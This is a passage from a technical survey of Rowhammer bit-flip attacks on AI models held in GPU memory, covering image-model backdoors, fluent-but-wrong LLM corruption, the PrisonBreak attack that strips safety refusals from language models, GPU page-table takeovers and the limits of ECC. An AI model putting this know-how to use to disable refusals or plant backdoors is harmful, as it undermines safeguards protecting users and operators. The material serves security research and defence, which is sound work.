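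Their own method first maps the weak cells, then counts every flip, including collateral ones, as part of the backdoor. It moves the model's pages onto memory pages whose known flips help the attack. For the INT8 version of ResNet-20, this took 70 to 86 flips in 13 to 16 pages. On all three modules, the trigger worked on about 90% of photographs, and accuracy on normal photographs stayed above 83%. The undamaged models scored 90% to 93%, so a careful owner could notice the loss.

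The flips account for only part of the 90% figure. The patch covers about a tenth of the picture, and Roy and colleagues had optimised it to confuse the model. Even with no damaged weights, it made ResNet-20 choose the attacker's label for 62% of photographs in the INT8 version and 49% in the FP32 version. On the Micron module, the flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%, increases of 33 and 41 percentage points.

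These models are also tiny. ResNet-20 in FP32 fills 265 four-kilobyte pages, or about one megabyte. Roy and colleagues leave language models for later work. Other researchers have studied attacks that make language models produce wrong outputs on chosen inputs. Examples include *TFL* (2026) and an earlier attack that forced a translation model to produce sentences the attacker chose.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

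In simulation, a few chosen flips can ruin a language model. *SBFA* crippled models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with only one flip. Another attack, GenBFA, used three flips to cut an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 67% to zero. But the model also started to write nonsense, which would alert its users.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for flips that would make answers wrong but leave the writing fluent. Making all of the correct text less likely also breaks the grammar, so they targeted content words. If the original answer named Mount Everest, for example, they looked for flips that made words such as "Everest" and "Himalayas" less likely. They also penalised flips that increased perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model and tends to be high for gibberish.

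*SilentStriker* tested five language models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights in INT8 and in FP4, a four-bit format. In the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B, 50 bit flips reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and this score fell from 66.0 to 61.1. The GenBFA attack reduced both accuracy and naturalness to zero. Most of the damage from *SilentStriker* came from the first 20 flips in INT8 and the first 40 in FP4.

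INT8 limits the error from each flip, so *SilentStriker* depends on many moderate errors in well-chosen places. This makes it harder to carry out than an attack that only has to make one weight enormous. Xu and colleagues simulated the flips and assumed that an attacker could flip each chosen bit precisely.

The attack makes a model useless without obvious signs. Someone who reads a few answers and judges them by their style would miss the damage, but an owner who runs an ordinary mathematics test would notice it because the score collapses.

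### Language models that stop refusing

*PrisonBreak* comes much closer to a hidden change in behaviour. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and Coalson and colleagues looked for bit flips that would remove the refusals without making the model worse at other tasks. They tested ten open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, all in FP16, and first simulated the flips.

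The attack was tested with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, and a separate model classified each answer as harmful or not. Before the attack, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 9% of the requests. After 5 to 25 flips, this rose to 90%. Average accuracy on eight ordinary tasks fell from 61.6% to 59.3%.

| Model | Flips | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in accuracy (points) |
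|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 5 | 12% | 94% | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 1% | 87% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 6% | 87% | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 | 8% | 98% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 25 | 9% | 81% | −4.1 |

Larger models were no harder to attack. The Vicuna models, which had the simplest alignment training, tended to need fewer flips, but the difference was small given the effort that goes into alignment. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how vulnerable newer models are.

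In Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful answers jumped at the sixth flip, reached 63% after ten and rose little after 20. An attacker who made only some of the planned flips might therefore still remove many refusals.

The automatic judge probably counted some nonsensical answers as harmful. Coalson and colleagues noticed this mainly with the simpler search, which often made models repeat phrases such as "sure" without answering the question. When they read the full attack's answers, they found far less repetition, and the repetitive answers still included harmful content.

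Coalson and colleagues suggest that the flips strengthen the model's tendency to respond, though they did not establish this by experiment. The flips don't seem to stop the model from recognising harmful requests. Earlier research had identified a pattern in a language model's internal values that is associated with refusing. In Vicuna 13B, this pattern was almost as strong after the attack as before it, even though the model now answered.

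A drop of about two points on ordinary tasks could easily be mistaken for normal variation between tests. An owner would need to test refusals specifically, using the copy of the model in GPU memory, because the file on disk is unchanged.

### Matching a chosen bit to a weak cell

A simulated attack can flip any bit, but a physical one needs a weak cell that is in the right position and flips in the right direction. The memory manager in the A6000 experiments let the attacker shift a model in steps of 256 bytes, or 2,048 bits. With steps of that size, hitting a particular bit takes a weak cell at that bit's position within a 256-byte block of memory.

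Suppose that weak cells are equally common at all 2,048 positions and that half of them flip in each direction. Any one cell then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting the chosen bit. With *N* weak cells available, the chance that at least one fits is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^*N*

*GPUThor* compares the number of flips per gigabyte that different attacks have produced, which gives realistic values for *N*. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an attacker who can move the model only in steps of two megabytes, the page size NVIDIA's driver normally uses. Each cell then has a chance of about 1 in 33.6 million.

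| Attack and card | Weak cells per gigabyte | Chance of a fit, 256-byte steps | Chance of a fit, 2-megabyte steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, A6000 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.00005% |
| GDDRHammer, A6000 | 758 | 17% | 0.002% |
| *GPUThor*, A4000 | 72,768 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| *GPUThor*, A5000 | 377,552 | Over 99.9% | 1.1% |

When *N* is small, the chance grows almost in proportion to it. With 256-byte steps, the chance reaches 50% at about 2,800 cells. An attacker can also raise the chance by searching more memory. At the lowest rate in the table, all 48 gigabytes of an A6000 would contain 768 weak cells, which gives about the same chance as one gigabyte at the GDDRHammer rate.

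Attacks that need many particular bits are much harder, because every bit needs its own fit. With 256-byte steps, the chance of fitting 25 chosen bits rises from practically zero with 758 cells to over 99.9% with 72,768. Better hammering has therefore helped attacks that need many flips far more than attacks that need one.

Even with a fit, the attacker can open only rows that hold their own data. In the A6000 experiments, this left only about the first two and the last two megabytes of each layer within reach. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 FP16 weights fills 32 megabytes, so about seven-eighths of its weights would be out of reach. If a search ignores this limit, most of the bits it selects will be useless on such a card.

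More weak cells also mean more collateral flips, which spoiled OneFlip on the DDR4 modules. This may be less of a problem in GPU memory. Assuming two-kilobyte rows, *GPUThor*'s results work out to about one weak cell for every four or five rows on the A6000 and about seven for every ten on the A5000. Most hits on the A6000 would then flip only one bit in the victim row. None of the three model attacks on a physical GPU involved such a high rate of weak cells, so no one has tested whether a hidden change would survive the collateral flips.

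### Refusals removed on a real GPU

Coalson and colleagues avoided the matching problem by first mapping the weak cells on an A6000 with ECC off, then looking only for useful bits that those cells could flip. This part of their work builds on *GPUHammer*.

The team found ten weak cells in eight banks. Two of them lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight and flipped from 0 to 1, and the search used only those two. If positions and directions were random, a group of ten would include two or more such cells only about 4% of the time. The team may have been lucky, or weak cells may be more common in certain positions. Seven of the eight flips in *GPUHammer* were in three of the eight bit positions in a byte. The calculation above assumes an even spread, so it is only a rough guide for any particular card.

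Two weak cells were enough for as many as 25 flips because the attackers reused them. When a shared GPU runs out of memory, some systems move an idle user's data to the computer's main memory and bring it back later. A flipped weight keeps its wrong value during the move. When the model returned to the GPU, the attackers could place a different weight on a weak cell and flip a bit in that weight too.

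| Model | Flips on the A6000 | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 19 | 12% | 91% | −2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 | 3% | 77% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 | 6% | 70% | −6.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 20 | 8% | 81% | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24 | 14% | 69% | −2.4 |

All the flips the search selected worked on the A6000, but the attack was somewhat less effective than in simulation. Llama 3 8B lost six points of accuracy, whereas the simulated attack had removed more refusals without reducing accuracy. In the simulations, 64% of the chosen bits were second-highest exponent bits, which change a weight less drastically than top exponent bits. On the A6000, the attack could flip only top exponent bits, so it had to make cruder changes.

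This is good evidence that physical flips can remove refusals, but the system was arranged to make the attack possible. It met the conditions for the attack on image models, and it also swapped idle models in and out of GPU memory, which let the attacker use the same cell more than once. If an operator kept a busy model permanently in GPU memory, the attacker could use each of the two suitable cells only once, making at most two flips. The much higher flip rates in *GPUThor* would make it easier to carry out the attack without swapping.

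### Results on physical GPUs

*GPUBreach* lists only two earlier kinds of Rowhammer attack on models in GPU memory, those that reduce accuracy and those that stop a model from refusing requests. The paper's own attack added a third result by changing program code. Researchers produced all three results on the A6000 with ECC off.

| Effect | Shown on a physical GPU? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image model made useless by one flipped weight | Yes | Lin and colleagues, five models |
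| Image models made useless by altered program code | Yes | Lin and colleagues, five models |
| Refusals removed from a language model | Yes | Coalson and colleagues, five models |
| Backdoor in an image model | No | Tol and colleagues and Roy and colleagues, in a computer's main memory |
| Language model made useless by one flip | No | *SBFA* |
| Fluent but wrong answers from a language model | No | Xu and colleagues, in simulation |

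The attack on program code suggests a way around the matching problem. Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in a page table so that the attacker's program could edit its own page tables and then read and write anywhere in GPU memory.

They used this access to look for a vulnerable instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which contained 5,436 candidate branch instructions. They changed branches at random 1,000 times over 24 hours without finding one that damaged all the models. By repeatedly narrowing down the candidates instead, they found one in less than two hours. Changing it made the models useless but altered their running time by less than 7%. Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy because users can't easily inspect the code on the GPU, but anyone who tested the models would see that they had stopped working.

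The same access would let an attacker write any value to any weight, including weights not stored in weak cells. Lin and colleagues did not use it to plant a backdoor or remove refusals. But an attacker could use it, without swapping the model or hammering its weights, to make the changes that *PrisonBreak* needed 19 to 25 separate hits to produce.

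## How a memory fault differs from a software attack

An attacker who can write any value to any weight no longer has to hammer memory, and the attack then resembles an ordinary software attack. But Lin and colleagues gained that access in *GPUBreach* by starting with a flipped bit. The owner of a damaged model needs to know what kind of problem it is, because restoring a file, updating a driver and replacing a graphics card fix different problems.

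The term "software attack" can mislead because Rowhammer also runs as software, in an ordinary program that hammers memory by repeatedly reading its own data. The attacks differ in the flaw they exploit. Rowhammer exploits weak memory cells, while a driver exploit uses a programming mistake in the driver, the privileged program the host computer uses to control the GPU.

### Seven questions about a damaged model

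These questions separate a memory fault from other ways in which a model can go wrong:

1. Does the fault or attack change the running copy of the model in GPU memory, the stored file, or neither?
2. Did anyone misuse a permission, either by using access that belonged to someone else or by making the system do something its rules forbid?
3. What trace remains afterwards?
4. Does a reload cure the problem? A reload here means reading the weights into memory again from the stored file.
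5. Can a patch, meaning a change to the software, remove the cause?
6. How precisely can an attacker choose what changes?
7. Does success depend on the individual chip, so that an attempt can work on one card and fail on another of the same model?

The table compares a memory fault with four alternatives. An adversarial input is a request crafted to make an undamaged model fail. Poisoned training data contains examples that an attacker planted to teach the model the wrong behaviour. A tampered weight file is one that someone altered after training.

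| Question | Memory fault | Adversarial input | Poisoned training data | Tampered weight file | Driver exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | Running copy | Neither | The weights during training, and so the file | Stored file and every copy loaded from it | Running copy, and perhaps the file too |
| Permission misused? | No | No | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes |
| Trace | A wrong bit until the reload, and a log entry if ECC notices | The request, if the operator keeps it | The planted examples | A mismatch with the original hash | Perhaps crashes, log entries or altered files |
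| Does a reload cure it? | Yes, until the next fault | No | No | No | It repairs the weights but leaves the attacker's access |
| Can a patch fix it? | Not the weak cells | Rarely, though filters or retraining may help | No, the owner must retrain or use an older version | It can close the way in, but the owner must also restore the file | Yes |
| Precision | Single bits, and only in weak cells | One request at a time | Indirect, through what the model learns | Any value in any weight | Any value, if the exploit gives full access |
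| Depends on the chip? | Strongly | Hardly | No | No | No, but on the driver version |

Rowhammer does not technically misuse any permission. The GPU checks every access a program makes, and the attacker's reads pass because the data is the attacker's own. No program issues a write to the victim row, so the GPU has no request to block. The attacker may still be breaking the law or a cloud provider's terms.

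Reloading a model fixes flipped weights only if the file is undamaged. Moving an idle model to the computer's main memory and back doesn't fix them, because that copies the wrong values too. A training checkpoint may also contain the damage. If engineers compute its hash after the flip, the damaged file matches its hash, and every reload restores the damage. The cause is still a memory fault, but the engineers have to treat the checkpoint as a bad file and go back to an earlier copy.

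Memory faults also depend on the chip far more than software attacks do. Hu and colleagues hammered 17 RTX A6000 cards with the same method for six hours each. One card had no bit flips, and the other 16 had between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte, a 17-fold range, although all the cards had memory from the same manufacturer. An attacker who has mapped the weak cells on one card has to map them again on the next.

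A driver exploit carries over to other GPUs much more easily than a memory fault does. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues produced real bit flips on one card. But the driver bugs they then exploited were present in a wide range of driver versions, and that part of the attack also worked on two other GPUs when they simulated the flip.

A memory fault also gives an attacker less precise control than a software attack. Someone with write access can choose any new value, but a hammered cell usually flips in only one direction. On the card Hu and colleagues used to compare their method directly with the earlier one, 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1, the harmful direction for a weight's top exponent bit.

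### A model that recovers after a restart

Suppose a hosted language model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. The operator hashes the weight file on disk and gets the same hash that was published with the model. They then restart the service, and the wrong answers stop.

A matching hash rules out a tampered weight file if the published hash is genuine and the service loads the file that was checked. Recovery after a restart rules out poisoned training data, because the restarted model has the same weights and would make the same mistakes. Recovery also rules out an adversarial input, but only if the operator sends the same requests before and after the restart. Otherwise, the errors may have stopped because the user sending the adversarial requests left.

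The damage was therefore somewhere in the running system. A failed memory cell would explain the evidence, but so would several other causes.

| Possible cause | What the operator would find on closer inspection |
|---|---|
| Flipped weight | The weights in GPU memory differ from a fresh copy in one bit or a few |
| Intruder who overwrote weights | The weights differ, by anything from one bit to whole layers |
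| Damaged cache of a shared system prompt | The weights match, and only requests with that prompt go wrong |
| Altered library code in GPU memory | The weights match, and other models that use the same copy of the library go wrong too |
| Defective arithmetic circuit | The weights match, and the errors return if the model goes back to the same GPU |
| Software bug that builds up over time | The weights match, and the errors eventually return on any GPU |

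If the problem disappears after a restart, a defective arithmetic circuit could still be the cause. A restart can't repair the circuit, but in a large cluster it may move the service to a different GPU. The next job on the old GPU would then be affected by the fault.

Answers could also improve after a restart even if there was no memory fault. Many services choose words partly at random, and a restart changes which requests the service processes together, which can also alter answers. The operator should therefore repeat each request several times before and after the restart and check whether consistently wrong answers became consistently right.

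The restart destroys the best evidence. To preserve it, the operator has to copy the weights out of GPU memory first, and can then compare the copy with weights freshly loaded on another card. Comparing the copy directly with the weight file may not work, because serving programs often convert or rearrange the weights as they load them. Few operators will want to keep a faulty service running while they do this, but they could stop sending it requests and start a second instance elsewhere.

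Even a single wrong bit would not show what caused it. An accidental flip and one caused by Rowhammer leave the same value in memory, and an intruder with write access could also change just one bit. The circumstances may narrow down the cause. If ECC was on, its log might show errors from around the same time. If no other user had access to the card, a co-tenant could not have used Rowhammer on it. Several flips in nearby rows on a card shared by strangers would be much more suspicious than one flip on a private card. A memory test might find a permanently faulty cell, but a clean result wouldn't rule out a one-time flip.

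An intruder who controls the host computer can also falsify the result of the hash check. An operator who suspects a break-in should compute the hash on a different machine.

### When a flip hits a page table

A bit flip in a page table is the hardest case to classify. The GPU uses this table whenever a program reads or writes memory, and an ordinary program can't edit it.

A bit flip in a page table entry makes the entry point to a different place in memory. Flipping bit *k* of the physical address moves the location by 2^*k* bytes. The flips that Lin and colleagues could use moved it by 16 megabytes to 32 gigabytes.

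Most new locations are useless to the attacker. But if the entry now points to another of the attacker's own page tables, the attacker's program can edit that table with ordinary writes and give itself access to any part of GPU memory. The GPU allows these later reads and writes because it checks them against the table the attacker has rewritten.

The flip is a memory fault by all seven questions. It happens in a weak cell on a particular card and misuses no permission. The steps after it are a software attack, in which the attacker can write any value anywhere on the card, no longer needs weak cells, and keeps this access even if the owner reloads the model. It makes more sense to classify each step separately, because different measures stop different steps. A driver update can't strengthen a weak cell, but it could keep page tables physically away from users' data, so that a flip in a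 row next to that data would no longer reach them.

Page tables are also an easier target than weights. An attacker who wants to change a particular weight needs a weak cell that fits a particular bit, but many entries in a page table would work equally well. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of the flips they found, and Lin and colleagues could use 9 out of 34. The two teams attacked entries of different sizes, which may explain much of the difference.

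Hu and colleagues measured 758 flips per gigabyte in their direct comparison, and 9.2% of that is about 70 usable flips per gigabyte. At that rate, the chance of hitting one chosen bit of a model was only 17%, even with favourable assumptions about moving the model. If the 9.2% share also holds on the least vulnerable of their 16 cards, that card would have about 21 usable flips per gigabyte.

### GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach

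Three teams disclosed attacks of this kind in April 2026: GDDRHammer (Hu and colleagues), GeForge (Wan, Guo and colleagues) and GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues), a successor to GPUHammer. All three attacks start from a program with ordinary user permissions.

| | GDDRHammer | GeForge | GPUBreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the flip corrupted | Page-table entry | Page-directory entry | Page-table entry |
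| Cards with real flips | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | One RTX A6000 |
| Access to GPU memory | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Access to the host computer | All of its memory | All of its memory, and root | Root |
| Did the IOMMU have to be off to reach the host? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did the attack need driver bugs? | No | None reported | Only to reach the host |

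A page directory sits above the page tables, and each of its entries points to a whole table. GeForge corrupts one of these entries so that the GPU uses a page table the attacker has forged.

In GDDRHammer, flipping the bit and taking over the computer took an average of 63.2 seconds over 100 trials, after the team had mapped the weak cells. To demonstrate their access, they read and changed a secret value that another program kept in the host's memory. The experiment therefore shows control of the computer but doesn't measure the effect on a model. They left ECC off, as did Lin and colleagues.

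The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that GPUBreach, unlike the other two attacks, works with the IOMMU on. *GPU Memory Exploits*, a web page about the other two, also states that GeForge can reach host memory only when the IOMMU is off. Even when the IOMMU keeps GeForge out of host memory, it does not protect the model's weights, because GeForge can still read and write the GPU memory that holds them.

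GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU because the GPU and its driver exchange messages through a small part of the host's memory, and the IOMMU must let the GPU write there. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver used values from that area without checking them. They used one of these mistakes to make the driver overwrite other memory and give them root access. They assumed that the attacker had already learned where the operating system keeps certain data, which would take a separate leak.

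Taking over the host therefore required both a hardware fault and a software bug. Fixing the driver would stop the attacker from gaining root this way, but they would still have full access to GPU memory. The takeover also leaves a trace, because the GPU stops working properly until someone resets it.

Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. When Hu and colleagues reported theirs, NVIDIA suggested making sure that ECC was on. This changes a setting rather than repairing the memory, which fits the view that no patch can remove the weak cells.

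### Confusion between the papers

The figure of 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 comes from GeForge. Schneier on Security attributes it to that paper, and Wan and colleagues themselves put it at over 1,100. It can't come from GPUHammer, which produced eight flips, all on an A6000. The GeForge team found 202 flips on an A6000, but individual A6000s differ so much that this doesn't show the RTX 3060 is generally more prone to flips.

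GeForge reaches the host's memory only when the IOMMU, which is a protection, is disabled. Tom's Hardware also writes that GeForge "works even when IOMMU is disabled", which reverses the condition.

None of the three teams reports a real flip on a card from NVIDIA's Ada generation. Hu and colleagues tested eight RTX 6000 Ada cards and found none. Refresh commands are further apart on these cards than on the A6000 (1,925 nanoseconds instead of 1,407), so the team could fit in 36 row openings per interval instead of 27, which should have made the attack easier. They suspect the memory has better defences. They describe it as GDDR6X, but NVIDIA's specifications list it as GDDR6.

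Lin and colleagues ran the last stage of GPUBreach on an L4, an Ada-generation card. They had seen no bit flips on the L4, so they simulated one. The test shows that the driver mistakes exist on an Ada system, but it doesn't show that hammering can flip bits in the card's memory.

### What GPUBreach did to AI models

The direct evidence about AI models comes from GPUBreach, in which Lin and colleagues altered NVIDIA's matrix library. The accuracy of five image models fell to about 0.1%, no better than guessing, although their weights were intact.

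The team also copied weights from language models, which took a minute and a half for a model of about 16 gigabytes. They calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, and compared them with those of four known open models with seven or eight billion weights. Fine-tuned versions scored at least 0.97 for similarity with the model they came from, where 1 is a perfect match. The Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so the margin was sometimes small. This part of the experiment identified a model's family and did not test whether the stolen copy would run.

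Weights are unusually easy to steal in this way because they stay in memory for as long as the service runs. In the same paper, the team tried to steal cryptographic keys that stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and recovered 44 of 1,000. An attacker who wants to alter weights doesn't need to act at a particular moment either.

### What a flip adds for an attacker with full control

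An attacker who already has full control of GPU memory gains almost nothing from further bit flips, because they can overwrite the weights directly. In its published review, the conference committee that accepted *GPUBreach* called the attacks on models and keys "not particularly impactful" because full read and write access already allows them.

Overwriting memory would also make the changes harder to notice. When Coalson and colleagues used bit flips to stop Llama 3 8B from refusing requests, the model lost six points of accuracy with real flips and none with simulated ones. Someone with write access could make exactly the simulated changes, all at once, even if the card had no weak cells where the flips were needed.

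An attacker with write access can change a single bit, and the result would look the same as a flip caused by hammering memory. The owner could mistake either for an accident, so hammering offers no extra deniability. Write access also lets the attacker pick a bit whose corruption does exactly what they want, whereas hammering may also cause unwanted flips nearby.

Bit flips could still help an attacker regain lost control of a system. The GPU's weak memory cells remain even after the owner updates the driver, closes the stolen account and reinstalls the system. An attacker who kept a map of those cells could return as an ordinary user and hammer the same card again. A driver update that moved the page tables might stop the old attack from working, but the attacker might still be able to corrupt the model's weights. The map is useless on any other card, so replacing the GPU would remove this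 advantage.

An attacker who controls the host may also not have full control of the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to keep even the host's administrator out of a customer's GPU memory. In that case, someone with root access could not simply overwrite the weights, and a bit flip might give them a way to alter them. Nobody has shown that it would, and Lin and colleagues list the effect of their attack under confidential computing as unknown.

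A bit flip is most useful to an attacker who can run ordinary programs on the GPU but has no access to other users' data. In GPUBreach, such an attacker went from user permissions to full control of GPU memory in 17 seconds on average, after spending about 21 hours searching six memory banks for usable flips.

Such an attacker might also find a software bug that gives the same access without a hardware fault. Earlier research cited in *GPUBreach* used bugs in phone GPU drivers to take over the operating system, and Lin and colleagues also cite work that altered models through memory errors in GPU programs. A software bug works on every machine running the same version, requires no search for weak memory cells, and doesn't depend on the type of memory, but the owner can patch it.

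Rowhammer therefore matters most on systems where the known software bugs have already been fixed. On an A6000 with ECC off, an attacker could still use a bit flip to get into GPU memory even if every driver bug were fixed, unless the driver also moved or checked the page tables. Turning ECC on makes this much harder, but CyberInsider reports that the *GPUThor* team has since gained root access through corrupted page tables with ECC on.

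## Error-correcting memory: what it repairs and what gets through

ECC uses extra stored bits to find and repair a flipped bit. This works well when flips are far apart. Most ECC codes on GPUs can't repair two flips in the same block, and three can make the hardware change a bit that was correct. In August 2026, *GPUThor* became the first published Rowhammer attack to cause both kinds of failure on a GPU with ECC enabled.

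### A small error-correcting code

Workstation GPUs use a SECDED code, which corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. A version for four data bits, known as an extended Hamming code, is small enough to work through by hand. In its eight-position block, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and position 8 holds a parity bit for the whole block.

Each check bit has a group of four positions, including its own:

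- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Each position's number is the sum of the numbers of the groups that contain it. For example, position 6 is in groups 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 = 6.

When the controller writes data, it chooses each check bit so that its group has an even number of 1s. It then chooses the parity bit so that the whole block has an even number too. Suppose the data is 1011. Group 1 has two 1s (in positions 3 and 7), so check bit 1 is 0. Group 2 has three, so check bit 2 is 1. Group 4 has two, so check bit 4 is 0. The block now has four 1s, so the parity bit is 0.

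When the controller reads the block, it counts the 1s again. Any group with an odd number fails its check.

| Positions that flipped | Groups that fail | Whole-block parity | What the controller does | Data the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None, if the program stops at once |
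| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7 | 1010 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | None | Odd | Flips the parity bit | 0101 |

When one bit flips, the failed groups add up to its position. If the bits in positions 3 and 6 both flip, the failed groups add up to 5, and a repair would change a correct bit. The parity bit prevents this. One flip always makes the total odd, so a failed group with an even total means that at least two bits have flipped.

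Three flips also make the total odd, so the controller treats them as a single flip. If the three check bits flip, the data is still correct, but the failed groups add up to 7, so the controller changes the correct data bit in position 7. This is called a miscorrection.

When positions 3, 5 and 6 flip, each group contains exactly two of the wrong bits, so every group passes. Only the total is odd, as it would be if the parity bit alone had flipped. The controller therefore corrects the parity bit and delivers data with three of its four bits wrong. In both cases it counts a corrected error, so the log looks the same as after a successful repair.

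In this code, every triple flip causes a miscorrection, because each possible result with an odd total matches one of the eight positions. Longer codes can leave some of these results unused, such as a code with 64 data bits and eight check bits, which has 128 possible results with an odd total but only 72 positions. If triple flips produced all 128 results equally often, the controller would miscorrect about 56% of triple flips and report the rest as uncorrectable. Four flips can go undetected. In the small example, if the parity bit flips along with positions 3, 5 and 6, every check passes and the log records nothing.

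### Check bits on real GPUs

NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code its GPUs use. *GPUThor* infers from earlier research and its own tests that the A6000 stores two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, one for each 16-byte half. Every uncorrectable error in its tests had at least two bit flips within 32 bytes. The hardware also corrected two flips in the same 32 bytes in some cases, which would make sense if each half had its own code.

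That description can't be completely right, because one byte is slightly too small. The longest block that a SECDED code can protect is:

longest block = 2^(*r* − 1) bits

Here *r* is the number of check bits, including any parity bit, and the block includes those bits. The small code has four check bits, so it can protect at most eight bits, which is its length. Eight check bits can protect at most 128 bits, but 16 bytes of data plus one byte of check bits comes to 136. A code with too few check bits would mistake some double flips for single ones and miscorrect them. The team reports no double flip of that kind, so the real code may combine its two bytes differently. An attacker faces a similar practical limit, since the hardware can repair one flip in a small block but usually not two.

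GPUs differ in where they store ECC check bits. On a GDDR6 card, system-level ECC stores them in ordinary memory, which reduces usable capacity, and it is usually off until the owner turns it on. HBM has extra storage for check bits, so data-centre cards that use it normally run with ECC on and lose no capacity.

*GPUThor* reports that HBM3 and GDDR7 also support on-die ECC, which is built into the memory chip. Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC use it automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. A card can use on-die and system-level ECC together, and NVIDIA recommends system-level ECC for Hopper and Blackwell too.

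| | System-level ECC, GDDR6 | System-level ECC, HBM | On-die ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check bits are | In ordinary GPU memory | In extra storage in the HBM | Inside the memory chip |
| Usual setting | Off | On | Always on |
| What the owner can see | Counts of corrected and uncorrectable errors | Counts of corrected and uncorrectable errors | Few of the repairs, if any |

Two layers of ECC are usually better than one, but the inner layer can make some errors worse. Without its parity bit, the small code can correct single flips but can't recognise double flips. If positions 3 and 6 flipped, it would mistakenly flip position 5 too and pass on three wrong bits instead of two. An outer SECDED code could then miscorrect those bits if all three were in one block. No one has shown this on a GPU, but *GPUThor* cites successful Rowhammer attacks on DDR5, an ordinary computer memory with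 on-die ECC.

The owner also gets limited information from system-level ECC. On the cards in *GPUThor*, the driver counts corrected errors but doesn't record which bits flipped. For an uncorrectable error, it logs the location to the nearest byte. The corrected-error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising, so a heavy attack could look smaller than it was.

An attacker can use ECC's repairs to find weak memory cells one at a time, while ECC is still repairing every flip, and work out which ones share a block. Any user can read the corrected-error count, and a repair also delays the program that triggers it. In one measurement, a program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 when the GPU corrected an error.

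### What ECC costs

Storing two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data takes 6.25% more memory than the data alone. On a 48-gigabyte A6000, that is about three gigabytes, enough for 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. The loss matters most when a model only just fits on the card, because the owner might have to quantise it further or buy another card.

ECC also slows the card down because the GPU has to move the check bits as well as the data. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found that ECC made AI models run up to 10% slower on an A6000. At 10%, a cloud provider would need about 111 cards to do the work of 100. The extra cards are a substantial cost for protection against an attack that no one has reported outside a laboratory, which helps explain why some providers leave ECC off. But ECC also repairs accidental flips, so an operator gets some benefit even if no one attacks.

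### From a sufficient defence to a partial one

NVIDIA published its first notice about Rowhammer on GPUs on 9 July 2025, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a mailing-list post from an Israeli academic network. In the notice, NVIDIA wrote that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The evidence supported this at the time, since the only known attack had produced eight flips, no two in the same row. NVIDIA also warned that the risk depended on the memory, the platform and the system settings (The Hacker News, 2025).

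Researchers had used Rowhammer to get past ECC on DDR3 memory in 2019 and on DDR4 servers in 2025, which gave reason to doubt that ECC would protect GPUs for long. GPUs were safer only because attackers could not yet produce enough bit flips in their memory.

Journalists began to question the advice in April 2026, when Hu and colleagues published GDDRHammer. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could slow such attacks but not stop them. *GPUThor* states that ECC had been sufficient against all earlier GPU attacks. The flip rates suggest that both accounts are partly right.

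If flips fall at random among 16-byte blocks, the number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the flip rate:

double flips per gigabyte ≈ *F*² / (2 × 67 million)

*F* is the number of flips per gigabyte, and 67 million is the number of 16-byte blocks in a gigabyte. At the 758 flips per gigabyte that Hu and colleagues reported in their direct comparison, a 48-gigabyte card would have about 0.2 double flips, so most cards would have none. Their most vulnerable A6000 had 4,051 flips per gigabyte, or about six double flips across the card. ECC would probably have detected those six and stopped the program. No one had shown a way past ECC, but the worst cards were already close to producing errors it could not repair.

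### More flips, and more of them together

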